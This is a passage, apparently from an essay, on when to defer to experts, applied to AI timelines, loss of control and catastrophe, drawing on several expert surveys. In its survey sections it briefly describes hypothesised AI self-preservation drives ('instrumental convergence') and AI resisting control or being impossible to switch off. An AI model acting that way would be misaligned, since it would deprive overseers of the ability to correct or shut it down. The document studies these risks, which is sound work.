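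The useful evidence is therefore how many specialists changed their minds after studying the arguments, and in which direction. Muehlhauser believes that nearly all the theists in the field were theists before they knew the arguments. If so, their majority is weak evidence about whether the arguments are good. Lewis discounts the majority for the same reason, but still puts the probability that God exists at about 10%, because some extremely careful thinkers are believers.

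### Questions that no field has taken on

Sometimes a question has no group of relevant experts. Lewis calls this a gap in the epistemic market, and points out that public health experts who know a lot about smoking usually know much less about nicotine. Someone who reads for a few weeks might catch up with them on nicotine, though scattered specialists may know more than is apparent.

In *AI Timelines* (2021), Holden Karnofsky argued that no field was responsible for forecasting the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future. He put the chance at more than 10% by 2036 and about 50% by 2060. Such estimates require combining evidence from AI, neuroscience, economic history and probability theory. Karnofsky compared the task to predicting an election, which is a different job from studying how governments work. He didn't want to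 leave it to AI researchers, whom he compared to solar or oil companies forecasting climate change. They know part of the picture, but building a technology is different from forecasting it.

Karnofsky's estimates therefore had no expert consensus for or against them. He had some sympathy with readers who found the subject too wild and the group discussing it too small, and who wanted to wait until hundreds of experts had debated it. But he gave three reasons for not waiting. There might not be time for a field to form. Any fatal flaw in the argument was more likely to be found if more people took it seriously. And someone who always waits for a consensus will never be among the first to act on an important problem.

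These are good reasons to investigate and prepare, and a 10% chance of something so large could justify a great deal of preparation, but they aren't reasons to think the event is more likely. Suppose one person's impression is that transformative AI has a 70% chance of arriving by some date, and another's is that the chance is 1%. No body of experts contradicts either person, so if the lack of experts supported your own view, it would support both of theirs too. The lack of experts removes a reason to defer, but you are still as prone to error as a single judge typically is. An impression you can't check against experts therefore deserves less confidence than one that experts have confirmed.

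Karnofsky and his colleagues looked for people who might prove them wrong. They published technical reports on the main steps of the argument and paid for outside reviews. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, a critical assessment of the post, judged that credible experts had reviewed all but two of the reports. The reviews are some evidence for the individual steps, but weaker evidence for the conclusion that combines them, because machine-learning researchers reviewed the report on the cost of training and economists reviewed the one on growth. Karnofsky also conceded that the people with the best counterarguments might find the whole idea too silly to answer. If they would stay silent whether or not it was true, their silence isn't evidence either way.

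Lewis uses two substitutes when a question has no experts. The first is to check his answer against the views of experts in more distant fields. He once estimated how many years of healthy life a doctor saves over a career, and may know more about that question than anyone, since almost nobody else has studied it. He was reassured that his estimate fitted the view of more distant experts that medical practice played only a minor part in making people healthier. The second is to imagine a crowd of people at least as reasonable as he is and ask whether they would accept his answer. He lowers his confidence because an expert could probably have done the statistics better and reasonable people often distrust methods like his.

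Imagined peers can only raise objections that you think of yourself, so they can't replace real peers. They are more useful for finding reasons to doubt an answer than for confirming it.

Another danger of relying on distant experts is "epistemic trespassing", which the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne warns against and Levy describes as genuine experts making confident judgments about controversies in fields beyond their own. When a question belongs to no field, everyone who gives a complete answer trespasses somewhere. Hinton's Nobel Prize is excellent evidence that he understands neural networks, but much weaker evidence that he can predict how governments will respond to a dangerous one. It is safer to ask distant experts about the parts they know, as with the astronomers and the rocket scientists, and to acknowledge uncertainty about how the parts combine.

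### Three candidate expert classes for AI

Machine-learning researchers, forecasters and safety specialists all know something relevant to the timing, control and catastrophe claims. People's reasons for joining differ between the three groups, and probably bias their opinions in different ways.

| Group | What its members know best | How people enter it | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning researchers | How current systems work and where they fail | They choose to build AI, and publish or find jobs doing it | Optimism about their own technology, including its safety |
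| Forecasters | How often comparable events happen, and how to express doubt as a probability | They have predicted other events accurately, mostly in geopolitics | Expecting too little change when the past is a poor guide |
| Safety specialists | The arguments about control and catastrophe | Most join because the risk already worries them | More worry than equally informed people who chose other work |

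Machine-learning researchers have the clearest credentials, but many have spent little time on the arguments about risk. Forecasters have the best general record, though the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that those in a 2022 tournament were especially prone to underestimate AI progress. Safety specialists are experts in what Goldman calls a weak sense, which requires only thorough knowledge of the evidence and of other people's interpretations of it. Muehlhauser, who considered himself a candidate expert, wrote that such people had no uniquely good record of predicting AI's long-term effects.

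One reader of his post thought safety specialists were like philosophers of religion, since people who don't believe in dangerous AI rarely make a career of studying it. Another replied that parents teach children to believe in God but not in dangerous AI, so people have to encounter the arguments before believing them. A third pointed to the *Terminator* films. I think the second reader is partly right, because someone's decision to join a field after weighing its arguments is some evidence for those arguments. But any survey of specialists leaves out the people who weighed the same arguments and decided not to join.

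*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the first three surveys of the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel of the same name. The surveys had answers from 76 computer scientists, 76 people in the AI industry, 68 economists, 119 policy experts, 60 "superforecasters" with outstanding forecasting records and about 1,400 members of the public. The organisers recruited most of the experts from lists of prominent people, such as highly cited authors and contributors to leading models. About one in fourteen of the people on those lists took part.

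With so few taking part, the panel could easily be unrepresentative. 28% of respondents had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14% of those invited, and 8% worked at top AI laboratories, compared with 18%. When Murphy and colleagues weighted the answers to match the invited group, the overall results hardly changed. Weighting can't correct for differences nobody recorded, for instance if people with strong opinions about AI were more willing to join. But the differences between the four kinds of expert were small and rarely statistically significant, so on AI's progress and adoption it matters fairly little which of the four you treat as the expert class.

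The panel also questions the same people repeatedly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out that this may help to separate real changes of mind from noise. Muehlhauser gives an example where the two are hard to tell apart. At a physics conference in 2011, 42% of those polled expected a useful quantum computer in 10 to 25 years. At another conference on the same subject two years later, 22% did. Physicists may have become more pessimistic, or the two polls may have reached different people.

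The panel's forecasts of an AI catastrophe that kills over a tenth of humanity come from its ninth survey, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute asked about three dates, assuming either slow or rapid AI progress up to 2030. The median expert's answers were:

| Catastrophe by | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
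| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

If progress is rapid, the median expert puts the chance of a catastrophe on this scale from any cause at 15% by 2100, and attributes about two thirds of that risk to AI. If progress is slow, AI's share is roughly 30%. In their written explanations, optimists and pessimists agreed that fast progress would leave less time to adapt, but disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before one killed a tenth of humanity. The median expert puts the chance of a smaller AI-driven disaster, one that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, at 62% by 2050. The median estimate is 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public.

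The median expert's overall estimate for 2100 probably lies between 2% and 10%, but the two columns can't reasonably be combined into a more precise figure. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* points out that the 23% figure for rapid progress in an earlier survey is the panel's prediction of what share of its members would choose "rapid" in 2030, not the probability of rapid progress. The surveys also described a moderate scenario, for which there is no matching risk estimate.

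Safety specialists give higher estimates. In February 2026, organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders of work on AI safety and other existential risks, asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. The middle half of the answers ranged from 14% to 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%. Some attendees had already read memos circulated for the meeting, so the answers may not be fully independent.

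The 25% figure differs from the panel's figures partly because the questions were different. The summit question covered extinction or disempowerment from any cause, while the panel was asked only about mass death caused by AI. One summit attendee put extinction below 10% and considered disempowerment a significant possibility, but said disempowerment might not make the future bad. By Miller's standard, a group that uses "disempowerment" in such different senses has not yet agreed on what it is estimating.

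The gap on timing is harder to explain by differences in wording. The median summit attendee gave a 50% chance that by 2033 AI could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people. The panel's median date for its own milestone was 2050. That milestone required high performance in every occupation it covered, which pushes the panel's date later. But it excluded physical work, which the summit question included, and several attendees said that including it had made their dates later too. The timing claim is therefore common among safety specialists but departs from the broader panel's view.

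Neither survey asked directly about the control claim. Researchers who study how training shapes an AI system's aims come closest to being experts on part of that claim, though many entered the field because they expected trouble. Whether people would notice and correct a problem also depends on companies and governments, which these researchers may understand no better than other people do.

No group has a strong enough case to be treated as the only experts on the catastrophe claim. An estimate of 25% is typical of the safety leaders but well above the panel's on the nearest comparable question, while an estimate of 3% is typical of the panel but well below the safety leaders'. A person with either estimate disagrees with some well-informed people but isn't defying a consensus. Someone who is nearly certain of catastrophe, or nearly certain that it won't happen even if AI progress is rapid,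 is far from the median of both groups and can't justify this by saying that the field has no experts.

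## Checking whether the experts have examined the question

Experts usually deserve deference because they have done more work on a question than you have. If they haven't done that work, their agreement is much weaker evidence. A considered consensus is agreement among experts who have examined the question and the main arguments on it. Outsiders can easily confuse it with a reflex answer, which an expert gives on the spot from general knowledge of the field. People also mistake experts' silence for rejection, when it may only mean that nobody has asked.

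Lewis's *In defence of epistemic modesty* illustrates how the confusion can arise with public health experts who know smoking well and nicotine less well. Their agreement that smoking is deadly comes from decades of research. If you asked them about nicotine without the smoke, most might call it deadly too, but they could be carrying over what they know about cigarettes. You would then have a near-unanimous verdict from highly qualified people, few of whom had looked at the evidence on nicotine itself.

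The best sign that experts have examined an argument is that some of them have published replies to its strongest version. You can then see what they think is wrong and check whether the argument's supporters have an answer. A quicker test is whether experts know the argument's basic terms, though they may know the idea under another name. You can also ask them the same question in different words. People who have worked out a view should give much the same answer each time, though people repeating a familiar number will too.

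If these signs are missing, you can show the experts the argument. Lewis recommends this to anyone who thinks they have evidence the experts lack. If the experts change their minds, the evidence was as strong as it seemed. If they hardly change their view, that is a reason to think less of the evidence, since they may have known about it already and considered it too weak to discuss.

### A large majority with few informed members

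Suppose 100 experts answer a yes-or-no question, and 90 say no. Only 20 have studied the question, and they favour no by 12 to 8. The other 80 favour no by 78 to 2. If those 80 would have answered the same way whatever the truth was, their answers carry no information, and the majority shrinks from 90% to 60%. More often, general knowledge of the field makes such answers somewhat informative. If you count each of them as a tenth of a studied answer, the share saying no is (12 + 7.8)/(20 + 8), or about 71%.

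Twenty is also a small sample. Even if the 20 were chosen at random from the 100, the share of the whole group who would say no after studying the question could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 80%.

But people rarely choose what to study at random. Perhaps ten of the 100 suspected from the start that the answer was yes, and eight of them studied the question for that reason, along with 12 of the 90 doubters. The figures would then be the same without anyone having changed their mind. Or the 20 may have started out like the other 80, of whom one in forty says yes. In that case, seven or eight of them switched to yes after studying the question, and many of the 80 might do the same if they studied it.

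As with the philosophers of religion, you can't tell these cases apart without knowing what the 20 thought beforehand. The sample could also be biased in the other direction, because an expert who spotted a fatal flaw on the first page and stopped reading would not count as having studied the question.

### How well AI researchers know the arguments

Severin Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked AI experts how well they knew the vocabulary of AI safety. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly researchers who had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 (about 10%) replied. They rated their knowledge of eight terms on a five-point scale from "never heard of it" to "know it well".

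One of the terms was "instrumental convergence", the idea that an AI system would tend to pursue certain sub-goals, such as keeping itself running, whatever its main goal. The idea is a central step in many arguments for the control claim. The table gives the share of respondents who chose one of the bottom two options for seven of the terms.

| Term | All respondents | Academics |
|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem (making AI reliably pursue human values and interests) | 33% | 30% |
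| Scalable oversight (supervising AI that is more capable than people) | 58% | 63% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% | 70% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition (what humanity would want if wiser and better informed) | 77% | 80% |
| Logistic regression (a basic statistical method) | 2% | 0% |
| Empirical risk minimisation (a principle behind most model training) | 43% | 26% |
| Markov random fields (a type of probability model) | 41% | 44% |

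The abstract of Field's paper mislabels a figure when it says that only 21% of the experts "had heard of" instrumental convergence, which doesn't fit the 63% in the table. According to the body of the paper, the 21% are those who chose one of the top two options, meaning that they knew the term fairly well or well. Another 16% knew a little about it, so at least 37% had heard of it. Some of the 63% had too, because "heard of it" was one of the bottom two options.

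Even the correct figure needs context. More than 40% of these experts had little or no familiarity with two standard ideas from machine learning itself, so specialist terms in general aren't widely known among them. About half of respondents (51%) agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced AI, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts, so some of them must have accepted the idea without knowing its name.

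Respondents also rated nine statements about AI risk, which Field based on the main objections raised in 42 interviews with AI experts. The answers formed two clusters. In one, people saw future AI as a tool without goals of its own, thought we could always switch it off, and considered the catastrophic risks overstated. In the other, people expected AI to resist control and wanted researchers to worry about catastrophe. People who knew the safety terms were more often in the second cluster. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that we can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

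Respondents who were more familiar with instrumental convergence were less likely to believe that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23) and accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that belief. The 15% who were confident about the off switch are roughly four people. Safety researchers made up 9% of the sample, and Field recruited most of them through an AI safety fellowship. They presumably knew the terms and were already worried, which could account for part of the correlation.

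Field also ran an experiment in which each respondent read one of four short texts, assigned at random, and then rated the nine statements again. Three of the texts were warnings: an excerpt on alignment by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, Bill Joy's essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, and a dramatic near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, a WIRED news story about preventing malicious uses of AI, served as a baseline. Respondents found Russell's excerpt the most convincing. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but by too little to distinguish from chance. Only 87 people got past this stage, or about 22 per text, and the reading took less than five minutes. The results make it unlikely that a short excerpt greatly changes experts' opinions, but they can't rule out a moderate effect, and the experiment didn't test longer reading.

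### What researchers name as their main worry

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) reports the University College London survey, which avoided asking for probabilities. The team emailed 99,516 AI preprint authors between 20 June and 22 July 2024 and analysed 4,260 completed surveys, about 4% of the number invited. The paper gives a higher response rate, 7.6%, because it counts everyone who started the survey.

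One question was, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted the 3,718 answers by hand into 51 categories, placing some in two or three. Existential risk accounted for 3.4%. No worry dominated. The most common were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%).

The 3.4% depends partly on how the team defined its categories. "Alignment and control" was a separate category with 4.0% of answers, and "disempowerment" had another 1.0%. Ananya Karanam, who did most of the sorting, acknowledged in the summary for Responsible AI UK that it involved subjective judgment and that the 3% figure gives an incomplete picture. Together, the three categories account for at most 8.4% of answers, still a small minority.

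An open question like this shows what respondents think of first without prompting. It is good evidence that extinction isn't what most AI researchers think about when they worry about AI. But it doesn't show how likely they consider extinction or whether they have examined the arguments. A researcher who has studied and rejected the catastrophe claim will name something else, and so will one who has never thought about it.

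O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a normal technology, and 87% of their respondents thought its benefits outweigh or balance its risks. This conflicts much less than it seems to with the 2023 survey of AI researchers, which found a median estimate of 5% for extinction or severe disempowerment. Researchers can view AI favourably overall and still worry seriously about it. In the 2023 survey, 68% thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes such as extinction. Of the eleven AI-related scenarios the survey asked about, the spread of false information ranked highest, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern.

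### The AI Impacts surveys and their critics

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 survey, part of a series by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. The researchers wrote to everyone they could reach who had published in 2022 at one of six leading AI conferences and journals, and offered $50 for taking part. The invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress and didn't mention risk. They received 2,778 responses, from 15% of working addresses. They randomly assigned respondents different versions of many questions, so any large gap between the answers to different versions is probably an effect of the wording.

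| Question | One version | Another version |
|---|---|---|
| When is there a 50% chance that machines can outdo people at everything? | At every task: 2047 | In every occupation: 2116 |
| How long until there is a 50% chance for every task? | Respondents name the year for a given probability: 17 years | Respondents name the probability for a given year: 34 years |
| What is the chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment? | From future AI advances: median 5% | From human inability to control advanced AI: median 10% |

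Occupations consist largely of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do nearly every job. Grace and colleagues don't know why the dates are so far apart, but people may have become more cautious because they had to consider particular jobs, such as surgeon, before estimating the date for all of them. The median estimate for extinction from losing control of AI was also higher than the median for extinction from AI advances in general, even though the first is only one way the second could happen and so can't be more likely. Nobody saw both versions, so no individual contradicted themselves, but groups with well-developed views would not have produced these results.

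The time limit in a question can also affect the answer. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024), which draws on an interview with the economist Ezra Karger, reports that even some sceptics of AI risk see a real chance of catastrophe in the next 1,000 years. Someone can therefore give a very low probability for this century without rejecting the argument for AI risk.

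Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 survey's questions and declined to answer them. He said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of them took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". For some questions, respondents had to assume that AI able to outperform people at every task will eventually exist, which not every researcher accepts. Dietterich thought that almost any answer to such a question could be used to support alarming conclusions. He also doubted that most respondents were analyzing the risk carefully. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part and regretted it, complained that the survey's questions about extinction didn't specify how AI would cause it.

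Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should ask. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, she adds that people who quit because they dislike the topic can't have affected the results much, since 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. About 15% of the people who looked at the questions left without answering, as Dietterich did, but most of them probably left before reaching a mention of extinction.

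Dietterich's point about the assumption is fair for the question about whether superhuman AI would be good or bad overall, where the median for extremely bad outcomes was 5%. But the three questions about extinction made no such assumption, and their medians were 5%, 5% and 10%, so the assumption doesn't explain the headline figure. His doubt about careful analysis is harder to answer, and one of Grace's own defences strengthens it. She points out that researchers who had thought little or very little about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. This is good evidence that worried people did not inflate the result by volunteering in large numbers, but it also means that people who had barely considered the subject gave the same typical answer as the whole sample.

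Researchers who said they had thought about these impacts "a lot" or "a great deal" gave a median of 9%. Grace and colleagues caution that thinking about a subject may improve predictions, but that people may also think about it because they are worried. A table in their paper shows a much larger gap, with 71% of those who had thought more, and 34% of those who had thought less, giving extremely bad outcomes more than a 10% chance. The table and the paper's medians can't both be right, because the median for such outcomes is 5% in both groups, and if 71% of a group answered above 10%, its median would be above 10% too.

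Such numbers were even more unstable in a 2023 study by Karger and others. College graduates gave estimates of existential risk from AI that were almost a million times lower after seeing the odds of rare events, such as being killed by lightning. AI Impacts replies that only one study has found this effect. If thinking about other rare events reliably produced much lower estimates, the researchers who had thought most about AI's impacts should have given lower numbers, but they gave slightly higher ones.

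### Why unfamiliar experts might worry less

Field suggests that scepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity with the literature than from disagreement with its premises. *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk disagreements in ML*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly suggests that most machine-learning researchers have no firm belief that advanced AI will go well or is far off, but assume things will turn out fine and see no need to change course without overwhelming evidence to the contrary. If this is right, their lack of alarm is not a considered judgment about the risk.

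But experts may also ignore a vocabulary because they have good reason to expect nothing useful from it. A physicist can reliably dismiss a perpetual-motion machine without learning the inventor's terms, because the conservation of energy, a well-tested law, rules out every design. More than half of the researchers in the 2023 survey thought that people's concerns about future AI risks were due to misunderstandings of AI research, at least to a large extent. Anyone who believes that has little reason to read further. However, AI researchers have no comparable law showing that capable systems will stay under control, so their dismissal is less reliable than the physicist's. Their general knowledge is still evidence, particularly about what current methods can do, but it doesn't settle the control claim.

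A third possibility is that people who are already worried read more, so their concern leads to familiarity. Any of the three explanations could produce a correlation like Field's. The random assignment of readings was a better test because it showed how researchers responded to an argument they hadn't chosen. Its weak result gives some support to the second and third explanations, but a test with 22 people per text can't rule out the first.

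*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a larger change of mind. It covers 89 people who attended a talk at Harvard in March 2026, where Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued that advanced AI could cause human extinction and a moderator then raised objections. Among people who had previously heard only a little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate of the risk, nobody lowered it, and the average estimate rose by 12 percentage points. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it. Before the talk, people who knew the arguments well were not noticeably more worried than newcomers, which suggests that familiarity and concern do not always go together.

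Most of the audience were not AI researchers, and everyone had chosen to attend. Some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker. Still, the newcomers' first answers were clearly not settled views, since an hour's discussion changed so many of them. Their second answers may not have been settled either, because the newcomers had not yet heard from a determined critic.

### What this means for the three claims

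AI researchers know a lot that is relevant to timing, but the dates they gave in 2023 varied so much with the wording of the question that they can't represent a considered consensus for or against the claim. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel, which answers repeated surveys and explains its forecasts in writing, comes closer to a considered consensus.

One part of the 2023 survey did something like what Lewis suggests and showed experts an argument for the control claim. Respondents read a summary of Russell's case that an advanced AI will give you exactly what you ask for, which may not be what you want. 54% then called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% considered it harder than other problems in AI, but they did not generally think it more valuable to work on now. Respondents can think the problem is important and hard without believing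 that AI will escape control, but an outsider who takes the control claim seriously isn't going against experts who have considered and rejected it.

This test gives less support to the catastrophe claim. Many of the researchers behind the 5% median had hardly thought about the subject, so the figure deserves less deference than a considered consensus would. But the median among those who had thought about it most was 9%. If worried people are more likely to spend time on the question, even 9% is probably higher than the field as a whole would say after studying it. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 40% therefore still has to explain why most researchers who have given the subject some thought give a much lower number.

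## Explaining why the experts are wrong and you are not

If the relevant experts have examined a question and you still disagree with them, you need a specific account of their error before you act on your own view. It isn't enough to say that experts have been wrong before, because that is equally true when they are right. A good account identifies a process that would lead well-informed people into this particular mistake. It also predicts other things you can check, such as similar mistakes elsewhere. You would have found it plausible before you needed it to defend your conclusion. Finally, the process must affect you less than it affects the experts.

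Yudkowsky gives an example of an explanation that fails. For years, some American babies who needed intravenous feeding died of liver damage, although a safer product called Omegaven existed. A cynic might suggest that parents don't care about their babies and only pretend to grieve. This mechanism would explain why nobody forced hospitals to change, but it also implies that few parents would go to great lengths to save their children. In fact, when nobody could legally sell Omegaven across state lines, some parents drove for hours every month to collect it from a hospital in Boston.

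An inventor who commented on one of Sumner's posts at Econlib had designed a small concrete house to withstand tornadoes, and about half a dozen engineers refused even to look at the plans. At first he blamed their intelligence and ethics. Then he found a better explanation, which was that most of them earned very good money by approving standard designs at almost no risk to themselves. If that was the reason, an engineer who was short of work might say yes, and the one who finally took the job was just starting his own firm.

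Yudkowsky also warns that there is only so much failure to explain, so every dysfunction you propose competes with the others as an explanation. Someone who always finds dysfunction could dismiss what physicists say about the Higgs boson by calling academia broken. If you would call a field dysfunctional 95% of the time whether or not it is sound, your verdict is no evidence about the field.

### Biases that anyone can name

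Many accounts of expert error are little more than accusations of bias. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, in *Caution On Bias Arguments* (2019), points out that you can find a bias to explain either side of almost any dispute. People might support moon colonies because they grew up on science fiction, or oppose them because they distrust new technology. Alexander thinks it is still fair to mention a bias if the listener doesn't know about it, as when a drug's manufacturer paid for the study showing that the drug works. He also accepts mentioning a bias if someone has measured it, or if you can turn to a less biased source. The less biased source matters most for dissenters, because it gives them something to believe in place of the experts' view.

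In *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, Ballantyne (2015) asks when you have good reason to call an opponent biased. The philosopher David Christensen requires a reason that doesn't depend on your original reasoning about the disputed question. Otherwise, you could argue "I'm right, so they must be biased" and dismiss anyone who disagreed, including people who know far more than you. Suppose you are at a school music contest and think Kirsten played much better than Aksel. The man next to you thinks the opposite, but then you learn that he is Aksel's father. You can discount his opinion because of what you know about parents, whatever you thought of the playing.

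Ballantyne adds that Aksel's father might be a professional contest judge with special training in avoiding favouritism. So you also have to look for anything that would correct the bias, which people seldom do. They tend to assume that they see the world as it is, so when a well-informed person disagrees with them, they look for reasons to distrust that person rather than reasons to trust them.

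People are also much better at seeing bias in others than in themselves, which psychologists call the bias blind spot. They judge others by behaviour but themselves by introspection, which is a poor guide because biased reasoning usually feels like any other reasoning. Ballantyne compares this to flying a small aircraft at high altitude, where a lack of oxygen can impair a pilot's thinking without her noticing. She should hardly be reassured if her fuel calculations still look right when she rechecks them, so she needs an oxygen detector. Dissenters who have rechecked their own arguments are in much the same position. Deliberately arguing against your own view can also backfire by leaving you more convinced of it.

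Some biases are especially common among dissenters. In *You May Be a Contrarian*, Hanson admits that people like him, who are eager to find mistakes in conventional wisdom, probably overestimate how often it is wrong. If you think the experts are wrong because they like to agree with one another, you should also consider how much your own liking for disagreement has influenced you.

### "How are you better?"

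Even if you are right about the experts' bias, they may still be better judges than you. Lewis's *In defence of epistemic modesty* asks anyone with a debunking argument, "How are you better?" He describes four ways such arguments fall short.

- The flaw may remove only one of the experts' advantages. If economists forecast badly and you forecast no better, you are level with them on forecasting, but they still know more economics.
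- The flaw may affect you too. Political ideology can distort an amateur's economics as easily as a professional's.
- The flaw may affect only the experts and still leave them ahead. Drug companies want their products to look effective, but this is easier when the products work.
- You may be better than these experts but worse than another group. If academic philosophers were hopelessly compromised on consciousness, you would still have to consider what thoughtful people outside universities believe about it.

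Lewis adds that most crackpots can explain why the mainstream ignores them, and that some of the harshest critics of the medical establishment sell complementary medicine. So having such an explanation does little to distinguish you from a crackpot.

Even a very successful debunking argument normally takes away a reason to think you are wrong, without giving you a reason to think you are right. Suppose the experts in a badly biased field reject 95% of false claims and 60% of true ones. If you would otherwise give a claim a 50% chance of being true, their rejection should still lower that to about 39%. If they would reject 95% of claims whether true or false, you should ignore them and stay at 50%. Their rejection would support the claim only if they rejected true claims more often than false ones, and Lewis finds it hard to think of fields that bad. Hanson makes a similar point about Yudkowsky's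 book in *Why Be Contrarian?*, where he says that broken institutions don't by themselves show that readers can pick the right side when experts disagree.

If you know how large a bias is, you can correct for it and keep the rest of what the experts know. Lewis imagines a person whose probabilities are 0.4 too high. You can subtract 0.4 and treat the result as a peer's opinion. You can sometimes do something similar with a whole field. Among philosophers, belief in God strongly predicts the view that free will is incompatible with determinism. Someone who is sure that God doesn't exist might therefore set aside the believers' opinions on this question. But the remaining philosophers are far from unanimous, so it would still be a mistake to be very confident that free will and determinism are compatible.

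### Arguments the experts have already heard

Some dissenters think a single argument settles the question. Lewis calls these "silver bullet" arguments and takes an example from introductory economics. If a worker's labour is worth less to a firm than the minimum wage, the firm will dismiss the worker. The worker loses a job and the firm loses someone it would have employed at a lower wage, so the policy seems to harm everyone. But in a poll, 38 US economists were fairly evenly divided on whether a minimum wage reduces employment among low-skilled workers, and more favoured the policy than opposed it. They all know the introductory argument, so those who support a minimum wage must think something else outweighs it. For instance, an employer with few competitors may pay workers less than their labour is worth, and a minimum wage can then raise pay without reducing employment.

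Yudkowsky once made this kind of mistake. His girlfriend developed a headache and saw blobs of colour that differed between left and right. He had read that damage to one side of the brain can cause lopsided symptoms and that strokes need quick treatment, so he was alarmed when the emergency-room staff left her waiting for a couple of hours. She was having her first migraine, and he now assumes that every nurse they spoke to knew it. He had read about rare brain injuries but not about the common complaints that emergency staff see.

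Sumner has a stricter requirement, that dissenters understand the experts' position and can explain why it is wrong. On Econlib in 2022, he imagined reading an article against evolution that he couldn't answer. He would still reject it, because about 99% of scientists accept evolution and presumably have an answer that he, as an outsider, doesn't know. It would be reasonable to accept the article only after he had learned what scientists think is wrong with it. People sometimes send him contrarian articles about climate change, and he says he would be much more impressed if they also sent the mainstream reply and explained why it fails. He applies the rule to his own opposition to government insurance of bank deposits, which he is willing to defend only because he thinks he understands why most economists support it.

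This rule is useful because non-experts can follow it. If you can't state the experts' objection in a form they would accept, you aren't ready to say it is mistaken. But many people can state the objection and still answer it badly, and the experts may have a further reply.

### Evidence the experts don't have

A common reply to Lewis is that you only need evidence that the experts' view doesn't already reflect, not better judgment than theirs. For example, a first-year student who notices that two columns in a famous dataset are swapped can improve on the professors' conclusion without knowing more than they do about anything else.

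The reply is correct in principle, but it depends heavily on what the experts already know. Suppose they give a claim a 10% chance, which is odds of 1 to 9, and you have an experimental result that is six times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. If they haven't seen the result, the odds become 6 to 9, and you should give the claim a 40% chance. If they have seen it, their 10% already includes it, and you should stay at 10%. If you think they are equally likely to have seen it or not, you should say 25%, the average of the two. Your estimate of the result's strength could also be wrong. If the experts would consider the result only twice as likely if the claim is true, the 40% falls to about 18% and the 25% to about 14%.

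The reply therefore succeeds when you have good reason to think your evidence is new to the experts and you can judge its strength without expert training. Facts about your own life often qualify. Lewis will believe people who say a diet helped their back pain, but not if they conclude that doctors know nothing about back pain. Clever arguments from public facts rarely qualify, since the experts may well have already considered them.

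Lewis recommends showing such evidence to experts, and passes on the philosopher Pablo Stafforini's idea for turning this into a bet. A contrarian and a sceptic hire an expert to read the contrarian's case. If the expert moves significantly towards the contrarian's view, the sceptic pays the fee. Otherwise, the contrarian pays. A contrarian who thinks the argument would persuade most experts should be glad to accept the bet.

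But experts can also be stubborn. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports on scholars who had taken part in joint projects with opponents of their theories. Asked whether either side had changed its beliefs, about 34% said yes, 24% said no and 41% said it was complicated. They rarely gave up their original theory. So failing to persuade one expert may not tell you much about your argument. If a strong argument would persuade 40% of experts and a weak one would persuade 20%, one unpersuaded expert reduces the odds that your argument is strong by only a quarter. Ten unpersuaded experts who judged it independently reduce those odds by about 94%. So it is better to ask several experts, and to choose ones who haven't spent years defending the opposite view.

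### Do AI researchers neglect future systems?

People worried about AI often say that AI researchers spend their days with current systems, see them fail, and therefore give too little thought to what later systems will do. If so, researchers should underestimate AI progress, and by more than people who don't work on AI. We can roughly check this against the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, because four of its questions about AI progress now have answers. The table shows how likely each group thought the actual results were.

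| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, an exam covering many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts did underestimate AI progress, as the account predicts. But the superforecasters, who were generalists, underestimated it more, so working with current systems is unlikely to be the main cause. The forecasters were too optimistic about some other technologies. They overestimated green hydrogen, and their median forecasts for how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air in 2024 were 32 to 60 times too high. The results suggest that people in general underestimated AI specifically, though four related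 questions are a small sample.

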